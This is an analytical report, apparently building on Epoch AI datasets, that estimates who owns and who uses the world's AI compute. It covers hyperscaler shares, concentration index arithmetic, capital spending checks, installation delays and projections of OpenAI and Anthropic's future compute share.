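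Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of this series because the figures weren't final. The available evidence for 2026 is mixed. Nvidia's other customers have been growing faster than the hyperscalers, which should lower the top-five share. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled within one quarter, and the TPUs that Anthropic didn't buy should raise the share.

### The unexplained remainder

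About a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or 17% of the world total, has no identified owner. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of it. Sovereign AI projects overlap with neoclouds, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations of its sovereign AI customers. Ordinary businesses and national laboratories own some of the rest. Tesla disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, 0.6% of the world total.

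A large neocloud share is hard to reconcile with an outside estimate that CoreWeave cited to investors, which said it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of compute, those 15 own less than 0.9 million H100e, which leaves at least 2.5 million for everyone else in the category. Asian clouds, dozens of very small firms and private corporate clusters could hold that much. Alternatively, some of it may belong to the hyperscalers, and Epoch AI has set their shares too low.

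Some of the compute counted under "Other" is in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e there in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian clouds. Moving those chips out of "Other" would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%, without changing the hyperscalers' share.

### The concentration index

With Google at 25% and the other four sharing 46% equally, the five hyperscalers contribute this much to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

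25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

An equal split gives the lowest possible result. The less even shares in the table give a little more:

25² + 16² + 13² + 11.5² + 5.5² ≈ 1,210

The unidentified owners can't add much to the index. CoreWeave and xAI together contribute about 26 points. Chinese customers are separate companies, so they contribute at most the 27 points they would as a single company. Epoch AI believes CoreWeave is the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, so the companies under "Other" should each have less than about 4.3%. Even if all of them were that large, they would add only about 73 points. The index for the whole world is therefore between roughly 1,240 and 1,340.

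American antitrust agencies would call a market with that score moderately concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines, which they kept after the change of administration in 2025. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for moderate concentration at 1,500 points rather than 1,000, so the same distribution would have counted as unconcentrated.

Google provides about half of the points, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of its TPUs. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, Google would have about 21.5% of the world's compute and contribute 460 points. At the high end, it would have about 27% and contribute 720.

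The index depends only on relative shares, so a moderate score does not mean that compute is widely available. The score would be the same if every owner had a thousandth as many chips. CoreWeave adds only 18 points, yet it owns more than eight times as much compute as the 100,000 H100s in the training example at the start. The absolute size of each fleet matters more than the index for judging how many organizations could train a frontier model.

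The index also doesn't account for ties between owners. Microsoft rents from neoclouds, and Nvidia invests in them partly so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market. The five hyperscalers are all American and subject to the same government. Someone mainly worried about what that government could order them to do might reasonably count them as one holder, whose 71% share would alone contribute 5,041 (71²) to the index. The index also doesn't distinguish chips that are for rent from Meta's, which offer little to a startup looking for compute.

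### CoreWeave, the best-documented owner

CoreWeave publishes enough information to estimate its fleet without analysts' splits. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the increase in power by the increase in chips gives the power needed for each one:

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 watts

An H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, and the rest goes to networking and other parts of the server. A separate calculation from the server's specifications gives 1,454 watts.

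In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divides the added power among chip models based on what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for installation delays, and assumes each Blackwell uses about 2,080 to 2,260 watts. It estimates that 497,000 chips were operating at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. The total of 852,000 in the table also includes chips that had probably arrived but were waiting for power.

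Epoch AI tests the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue. If CoreWeave rented out its Hoppers at $2 an hour and its Blackwells at $3, and customers used 80% of the capacity, the modeled fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. This is a fairly loose test, since none of the three assumptions comes from CoreWeave's accounts. At 90% use, the same fleet would have earned about $5.5 billion.

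CoreWeave's power capacity suggests that the estimate of its compute may be too high. The estimate implies 919 H100e per megawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had 864 in March 2026. CoreWeave should have had clearly less compute per megawatt than Abilene, because half of CoreWeave's chips were older Hoppers, which do less work per watt than Abilene's Blackwells. Applying Abilene's ratio to all 850 of CoreWeave's megawatts gives 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate. Keeping the 250,000 Hoppers and applying the ratio only to the 490 megawatts added in 2025 gives about 673,000 H100e, 14% below the estimate.

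That result is far below Epoch AI's 90% range, which allows an error of only about 3%. Abilene may have had spare power, in which case the original estimate could still be right. But the discrepancy suggests that the published range is too narrow, even for the owner that discloses the most. CoreWeave's share of the world total would fall only slightly, from about 4% to a little under 4%.

### Why the published share rose from two-thirds to 71%

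Epoch AI has published more than one version of the top-five share. In the newsletter presenting its new dataset, it put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The current series runs from 63% to 71%.

An error in the data explains most of the change. On April 15, Epoch AI reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so it had counted them twice. This had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The hyperscalers' own total was correct, but Epoch AI was dividing it by too large a number:

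before: 14.2 million ÷ 21 million ≈ 68%

after: 14.2 million ÷ 20 million = 71%

Epoch AI's launch announcement is dated April 6, nine days before the correction, but it gives the share as over 70%, so Epoch AI may have updated the text later. A reader comparing the newsletter with the current series could mistake a bookkeeping correction for a sudden jump in concentration.

The correction also raised the figure for early 2024, from about 60% to 63%, so the increase over two years stayed at about 7 or 8 points. In this respect the trend is more reliable than the level, because an error that affects every quarter similarly largely cancels out when quarters are compared.

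### Which errors matter

Epoch AI runs its model thousands of times, drawing new values each time for the number of chips sold and each company's share of them, and reports the middle result with a 90% range. It warns that the ranges for different owners are correlated. For example, if company A has 13% of Nvidia's compute, company B has 12%, and the total is between 12 and 14 million H100e, then A has 1.56 to 1.82 million and B has 1.44 to 1.68 million. The ranges overlap, but A is ahead in every case because both amounts are shares of the same total.

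For the same reason, errors in the number of Nvidia chips hardly affect the top-five share. If Nvidia had sold 10% more than Epoch AI estimates, the top five would own about 0.8 million more H100e, but the world total would be 1.3 million larger, so their share would fall from 71% to about 70%. Errors in the TPU estimate matter only a little more. Across that estimate's 90% range, the top-five share stays between about 70% and 72%, though Google's own share moves by more than 5 points.

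Errors in dividing purchases among the five tend to offset one another. Nvidia's statements limit how high or low the estimate of the hyperscalers' combined share can be, so if Microsoft bought less than Epoch AI assumes, one or more of the others probably bought more. The estimate of the top five's combined share is therefore much more certain than the estimate for any individual company.

Delays between sale and installation affect the amount of compute in use more than its distribution. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that with a three-month delay, about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e would be in operation, and 16 million of the world's 20 million, which leaves Google's share at 25%. The top five owners' combined share would be about a percentage point lower, because that share was still rising. Delays would distort the shares more if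 some owners installed chips faster than others. The dataset also slightly understates xAI's share, because it counts most owners' chips from the time of sale but xAI's mainly from the time its buildings began operating.

Joint ownership is a small problem so far. Outside investors own part of xAI's second Memphis site, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to xAI. Joint ownership will matter more once Meta's Hyperion data center, which will also have outside co-owners, is in use. Hyperion would still count as Meta's if chips are divided by who directs them, but not if they are divided by who bears the financial risk.

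### If the Nvidia shares are wrong by five points

Nvidia's chips provide about 65% of the world's AI compute, and the five hyperscalers own around 60% of that. Their Nvidia chips therefore account for about 39 percentage points (0.60 × 65) of their 71% share of the world total. Google's and Amazon's own chips add about 25 points, and AMD's chips make up most of the rest.

If the true share of Nvidia's compute is 55% or 65% instead of 60%, the top-five share changes by 5 × 0.65, or about 3 points:

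at 55%: 71 − 3.25 ≈ 68%

at 65%: 71 + 3.25 ≈ 74%

An error of that size is plausible because Nvidia rounds its statements loosely and its quarterly figures vary a lot. The error would be larger if Epoch AI had misread "large cloud service providers" and the phrase had always included Meta. The five would then own about 50% of Nvidia's compute and 64% to 65% of the world's. The 59% calculated from Nvidia's later accounts makes this unlikely.

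If the estimates for all five companies were off by five points in the same direction, the errors would add up to 25 points of Nvidia's compute and move the top-five share from 71% to either 55% or 87%. The five would then have provided about 35% or 85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and Nvidia has never reported a share close to either. Moving five points from Microsoft to Oracle would leave the top-five share at 71% but lower the concentration index by about 47 points.

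The five hyperscalers would own less than half of the world's AI compute only if their share of Nvidia compute were below about 28%, which is 32 percentage points lower than estimated. Microsoft and Meta alone probably have more than that.

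## What hyperscaler capital spending shows

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on lasting assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. The hyperscalers report their capex every quarter but not their chip purchases, so readers can use it to check the ownership shares estimated from Nvidia's customers. Spending plans also give an early indication of how those shares are changing, because companies announce them months before the chips arrive.

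### Spending from 2024 to 2027

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table gives annual figures in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 80 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | about 90 | 195–205 |
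| Microsoft | about 76 | about 110 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | about 11 | about 35 | about 50 |

Alphabet's 2024 figure comes from Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and those for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta come from the companies' accounts. Oracle's last two figures don't cover calendar years. The $35 billion is for the four quarters to November 2025, and the $50 billion is Oracle's December 2025 forecast for its fiscal year ending in May 2026.

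The first four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025. In January 2026 their plans for the year added up to at least $640 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and by October those plans had grown to $720–740 billion. They have given no figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion that year.

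Such comparisons can easily go wrong because companies' fiscal years differ. The quarter that ended on September 30, 2026 was the third of Amazon's fiscal year but the first of Microsoft's fiscal 2027, as Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows. Microsoft's capex for fiscal 2026 therefore includes the $34.9 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025, while its capex for calendar 2026 includes the $45.2 billion it spent in the September 2026 quarter.

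### What the money buys

Amazon has the largest budget but probably doesn't spend the most on compute. Its $220 billion budget includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and a large minority of its capital spending usually goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. In the third quarter, its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in capital spending, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text gives 73%, which doesn't match his own figures.) At that 65% share, AWS would get about $143 billion of the full-year budget, well below Alphabet's or Microsoft's total and about the same as Meta's.

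Even when nearly all of a company's capital spending goes to data centers and the equipment in them, much of it doesn't buy chips. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centers, a category that normally includes power and cooling equipment as well as the building. Servers also contain ordinary processors and storage, so AI chips account for less than 65% of the spending.

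The mix can change quickly. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), roughly half of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2025 went to processors, both AI chips and ordinary ones. A year later about three-quarters went to short-lived assets, mainly the same kinds of equipment, as the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports. The two categories are close enough for a rough comparison:

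2025: $34.9 billion × 0.50 ≈ $17 billion

2026: $45.2 billion × 0.75 ≈ $34 billion

Microsoft's spending on computing equipment roughly doubled, while its total capital spending rose by only 30%. Its computing capacity probably grew less than the equipment spending suggests, because part of the increase reflects higher prices for memory and storage.

### Spending that capex leaves out

Capital spending figures differ in which leases they include. Microsoft's cash capex in the third quarter was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Its total capex of $45.2 billion also includes finance leases, long contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Neither figure includes ordinary leases, and both kinds of lease enter the accounts only when they begin. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed $130.5 billion of data-center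 and energy leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

Leases can also cause double counting. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, so its capex evidently includes some capacity that they build. Those companies may count the same data centers in their own capex, so adding a neocloud's capex to its largest customer's could overstate what the two have bought.

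Joint ventures move spending to outside investors. Meta owns 20% of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. Meta's share of the cost is $8.2 billion. The other $32.8 billion will not appear in its capex during construction, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether Meta's own share will appear there.

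Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods in the future, are much larger than capex. They count as capex only once the goods arrive, and only if the goods are lasting assets. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. That total includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and some of the contracts run past 2031, so it doesn't show how much compute Alphabet has on order. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's commitments at $811 billion, the most of any company in the comparison. If both figures use the same definition, Google added over $110 billion in about a quarter.

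Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and would have to pay if the tenants did not. The guarantees help smaller companies raise money for compute that Alphabet will not own.

Chips that a company buys for resale don't count as capex either. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to customers, and its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027. Excluding these chips from capex helps anyone studying ownership, because the buyer will own them.

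### Checking Microsoft's and Meta's shares

Despite these gaps, capex can show whether an estimate of a company's Nvidia purchases is plausible. Epoch AI uses it for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI compute. The check calculates what part of a company's capex would have gone to Nvidia:

ratio = Nvidia's data-center revenue × the company's share ÷ the company's capex

Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $115 billion in fiscal 2025 and $194 billion in fiscal 2026, which nearly match calendar 2024 and 2025. For Meta in 2024, with the 11% share that analysts' estimates imply, the calculation is:

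$115 billion × 0.11 ÷ $39 billion ≈ 32%

The same method gives the other ratios, using the capex figures above.

| Company and assumed share | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 21% | 32% | 37% |
| Meta, 11% | 32% | 30% |
| Meta, 13% | n/a | 35% |

Microsoft's ratio rises, as expected when AI takes up more of its budget. With a constant share of 11%, Meta's ratio would have fallen in a year when its capex grew by 85%, which Epoch AI considers the wrong direction. Epoch AI therefore adopted a share of about 13% for 2025, which makes the ratio rise slightly.

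This support is weaker than it may appear. A share of 12% would have kept Meta's ratio at 32%, so about half of the adjustment depends on assuming that the ratio rose, not just that it didn't fall. The ratio may also have fallen slightly, since Meta was constructing large buildings, installing its own chips and buying from AMD. Epoch AI also sketched a second model, which uses each company's capex to estimate how much would have gone to Nvidia. It gives about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI considers both results consistent with its estimates, but together they are five points lower. An error of that size would put the top five owners' share of the world's compute at about 68%, as calculated above.

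Google and Amazon are harder to check because they spend heavily on their own chips. Google's 2025 capex was about $18 billion higher than Meta's, yet Epoch AI believes Google bought less from Nvidia. That is possible because Google paid $12–13 billion for TPUs alone, and probably several times as much for the servers and buildings to house them. For Oracle, a 7.5% share of Nvidia's revenue gives a ratio of 42%, which is higher but reasonable because Oracle spends little on buildings.

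### Whether the chips are running

Capital spending and sales figures show what companies have bought, which may be far more than they have installed. Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. He bases this partly on companies' "construction in progress", an accounting category for assets they have paid for or received but not yet put into service.

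Construction in progress is a poor measure of idle chips because it also includes unfinished buildings and power equipment, and it grows whenever construction speeds up. If every dollar of capex stayed in this category for six months, the balance for the four largest spenders would equal their last two quarters of capex, about $380 billion, even if no chip waited longer than planned.

A source familiar with Microsoft's capacity told Zitron and The Guardian that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips, using 1.993 gigawatts. Bloomberg later reported that about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of capacity were centered on AI chips. Zitron takes the gap between 2 and 12 gigawatts as evidence that Microsoft has misled people about its AI capacity. Microsoft says AI tools also need large numbers of ordinary servers.

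The power figure is surprisingly low for that many chips:

1.993 gigawatts ÷ 2.2 million chips ≈ 906 watts

CoreWeave needed about 1,470 watts per Hopper chip, including networking and the rest of the server. At that rate, Microsoft's chips would need at least 3.2 gigawatts. The 2 gigawatts therefore probably covers little more than the chips themselves, and AI uses more of Microsoft's capacity than Zitron's comparison suggests. The other gigawatts also run Microsoft's ordinary cloud business, so they aren't a measure of how many AI chips are in storage.

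The chip count is more useful. Zitron describes the fleet as mostly H100s and H200s with "a decent amount" of Blackwells. If 30% are Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, the fleet is about 3.2 million H100e, which is what Microsoft is roughly estimated to have bought by the end of 2025. The Guardian published its investigation in August 2026, so Microsoft would have been installing chips about seven or eight months after buying them. If only 10% are Blackwells, the fleet is 2.5 million H100e and the delay is close to a year. Either delay is substantial, but neither supports a claim that installation takes years. Zitron was unsure at first whether the count included chips reserved for OpenAI. If it didn't, the true delay is shorter.

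Alphabet's accounts allow a separate test, because a company begins to depreciate equipment (to spread its cost over its useful life) only once the equipment is ready for use. Alphabet's quarterly depreciation rose by about $2.8 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion. Assume that 65% of its capex buys equipment that lasts six years, or 24 quarters, and that the rest buys buildings that last 20 years on average, or 80 quarters. A year's capex of $90 billion, the amount for 2025, would then add:

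$90 billion × (0.65 ÷ 24 + 0.35 ÷ 80) ≈ $2.8 billion

The increase is therefore about what one would expect if the assets entering service over those twelve months were paid for in 2025, seven or eight months earlier on average. If Alphabet had paid for them in 2024, when capex was $52.5 billion, depreciation would have risen by only $1.7 billion. The actual delay may be even shorter, because older equipment was dropping out of the depreciation total at the same time. The result depends on the assumed lifetimes and covers buildings as well as chips, but it is hard to reconcile with chips sitting in storage for years.

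Cloud companies' statements about demand are less conclusive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year at a steady pace, and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. Microsoft says demand still exceeds its supply, according to 格隆汇, and *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports rapid growth at Google. These statements suggest that customers want the chips, but they don't rule out a backlog of unused chips, because a company can be short of working capacity while chips wait for electricity. Microsoft's chief executive has said that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in.

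Zitron is right that many chips are waiting to be used at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet running. But a delay of several months produces a backlog of that size when sales grow this fast. Even if a third of the top five's chips were idle and everyone else's were running, the five would have 62% of working compute rather than 71%.

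### How public budgets compare

Government programs for AI compute are small next to these sums. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund, then worth about $21 billion, for up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest American spenders invested that much about every nine days.

If all five sites used Blackwells, they would hold about 1.25 million H100e, somewhat more than the Abilene campus alone had in November 2026. At Abilene's capital cost per unit of compute, the sites would cost about $38 billion, so private investors would have to provide a large part of the money. The program would hardly change the world distribution of compute, but it could matter a great deal to European researchers and startups that need guaranteed access.

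China's best-known state fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, for its third phase in 2024. That is slightly more than Microsoft's capital spending in the latest quarter, but it is meant to last for years. The fund invests in companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment, so it adds to compute only indirectly. A separate state AI fund set up in early 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. These totals understate Chinese public spending, because local governments also subsidize data centers and state-owned telecom companies buy compute themselves.

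### Falling share prices and the effect of a cut

The companies' October reports gave little sign that falling share prices had changed their spending plans. Alphabet's shares dropped sharply after its results, and Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading, as investors worried about the cash both were using. Both companies still kept their forecasts for 2026 and repeated that they would spend more in 2027. Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft made a cut of the same size because of late deliveries, and Yicai reports that Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the following quarter. The companies announced all of these plans before the steeper fall in AI shares on November 5, so the plans don't show how they responded to it.

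Capital spending is straining the companies' finances. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the same period, which it attributed mainly to investment in AI. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equaled 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income fell 37% even though revenue rose 26%.

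If investors stopped lending, Alphabet could fund about 82% of its third-quarter capex from its operations, and Amazon about 80% of its capex over the past year. Both could therefore continue without new borrowing if they cut capex by around 20%, though they would have nothing left for shareholders. Neoclouds would probably have to cut more deeply, because they have no advertising or retail business to draw on and many borrow against their chips and customer contracts. Some also depend directly on larger companies as tenants or, in Alphabet's case, as guarantors.

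A fall in spending would increase the hyperscalers' share of new chips if they cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than other buyers did. Suppose buyers worldwide had planned to acquire 25 million H100e in a year, 72% of it for the five hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers cut their purchases by 20% and everyone else by 50%, the five would acquire 14.4 million and the others 3.5 million, which would raise the hyperscalers' share to 80%. The hyperscalers might also increase their share of installed compute by buying data centers from neoclouds that could no longer pay their lenders.

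Concentration could instead fall if the hyperscalers cut back while outside customers kept ordering compute. Chips are scarce and Nvidia wants a broader set of buyers, so it could offer neoclouds better terms on the chips the hyperscalers didn't buy. If the hyperscalers cut back by 20% and others bought everything they had planned, the hyperscalers' share of new chips would fall to 67%. Smaller owners would need to keep their access to credit, so this is more likely if one or two hyperscalers decide to save money than if there is a general loss of confidence in AI.

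## Who uses the compute and who can direct it

Chip purchases and budgets show who pays for AI compute, but not whose models run on it. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched the AI Chip Users dataset, which estimates all the compute that each of five leading American developers uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. The table gives the figures for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
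|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running if installation took three months, and 31% of the 20 million sold by then. The first share is the better measure because the estimates of use cover only working chips. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the true share is probably between a third and just under a half.

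A six-month delay would leave only 12 million H100e running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be 51% of that. But a longer delay would also leave fewer of Google's and Meta's chips running, which would lower the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%.

### How firm the estimates are

OpenAI's figure has the best support, because the company disclosed that its data-center power was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. As with CoreWeave, the conversion to compute depends on the mix of chips. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that a megawatt supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gave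 1.64 million H100e. The main risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, which would cut the estimate to just over 1 million. Epoch AI puts the chance of that at 10%.

For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, probably made up 52% of that power. Epoch AI puts the rest of the fleet at about 977:

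0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per megawatt

861 × 1,377 megawatts ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo put its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap, or the memo could be wrong. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic held Trainium chips alone equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, so Anthropic's total is unlikely to be far below a million.

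The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how each parent company divides its chips. Google said that its cloud business gets about half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall. About 69% of Google's 5 million H100e were running:

5 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

DeepMind's share of Google's compute could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's chips, an assumption it calls "vibe-sy".

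Epoch AI's dataset also uses different methods to count compute for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI probably leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise that total by as much as 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, so its total includes them.

### What the rest of the compute does

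About 10 million working H100e remain. Much of this compute runs recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos, so it has a strong reason to keep using the chips this way. Google has similar needs for advertising, and also uses compute for search, translation and self-driving cars.

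Cloud customers use another large part. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but it lists several likely users: smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and groups working on image generation, biology and robotics. The remainder also includes compute used by Chinese developers and for Microsoft's and Amazon's own models.

Renting appears to make the use of AI compute less concentrated than its ownership. Google uses about 2.3 million H100e itself and Meta 1.8 million, counting all internal uses, including recommendations. Together with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, they used about 48% of working compute, while the top five owners hold 71%. The five users contribute about 520 points to the concentration index, compared with roughly 1,210 for the five owners. Microsoft or Amazon may use more than SpaceXAI, which would raise both figures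 for the top five users somewhat.

### Projections for OpenAI and Anthropic

That difference may not last. In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world total had tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and both keep up that pace, then after *t* years:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years. The world total now seems to be growing more slowly, which would make their share rise faster. The last column uses You's later finding that new capacity grew 2.5-fold.

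| Years | World total triples | World total grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

Using the 18% starting share implied by the September medians would delay the middle column by about four months, but the growth rates matter far more. If the two companies only tripled their compute each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need five years to reach half. The latest spending data leave both outcomes open. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold. A dollar buys more compute each year as chips improve, but a shortage raised rental prices by about 30% early in 2026.

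Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected in an August 2026 interview that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him as saying that the labs' compute triples each year while everyone else's doubles. From a 20% share, those rates would not give the two companies a majority until 2029. Patel's case also depends on which chips they get. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. He also says new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation.

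If the two companies got a third of the capacity added in 2026 and half of that added in 2027, when chips become three times as efficient, they would end 2027 with about 45% of the world's compute. Their 25 gigawatts of new chips from 2027 would do as much as 75 gigawatts of older ones, more than the roughly 48 gigawatts running worldwide a year earlier. But everyone else would get just as many new chips and would also hold most of the old ones. To pass half by the end of 2028, the two companies would need about 55% of the capacity added that year. Patel's date is therefore possible, but only if they buy more new capacity than all other buyers combined.

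### What would stop the rise

AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world total only until there is little left to take from others. If all five developers in the dataset quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their combined share would rise from 38% to 100% in just over three years. According to You's calculations, they could then keep quadrupling only if the world's AI capital spending more than doubled every year from about $1 trillion, which he thinks would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

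Limited supply could slow OpenAI and Anthropic sooner. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that supply shortages and the availability of data-center sites limited his forecast, and that memory shortages can delay installation, CRN reports. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to wait out or buy out other tenants' long contracts.

Revenue is another limit. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Lenders have so far accepted that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for one Anthropic expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. That analysis dates from August, before AI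 shares fell, and a larger company backed most of the debt.

### Deals that separate ownership from control

Signed contracts suggest that compute use will become more concentrated. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, AIStockWire (2026) counted $730 billion of compute contracts for OpenAI, $672 billion for Anthropic and $71 billion for Microsoft, which came third. The count includes only public contracts, at their maximum value, and omits the chips Google and Meta own and can use without a contract, so it exaggerates OpenAI and Anthropic's share of future compute.

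The 2026 contracts also make it harder to say who owns the compute. For example, AI XPV Platform was created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google-designed TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. It is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

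An equipment company holds legal title to the chips Anthropic uses, but other companies own the buildings. At Lake Mariner, one of the project's five sites, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the data center. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents it and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, can cover the missed rent and take over the lease.

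These deliveries could distort ownership statistics even more in 2027, when Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of TPUs, up from 1 gigawatt in 2026. Even at the efficiency of current TPUs, 5 gigawatts would equal almost 7 million H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a world stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, and the current total would also reach that level if it kept growing at its recent pace. Crediting both years' deliveries to Google would therefore overstate its share by about 8 percentage points.

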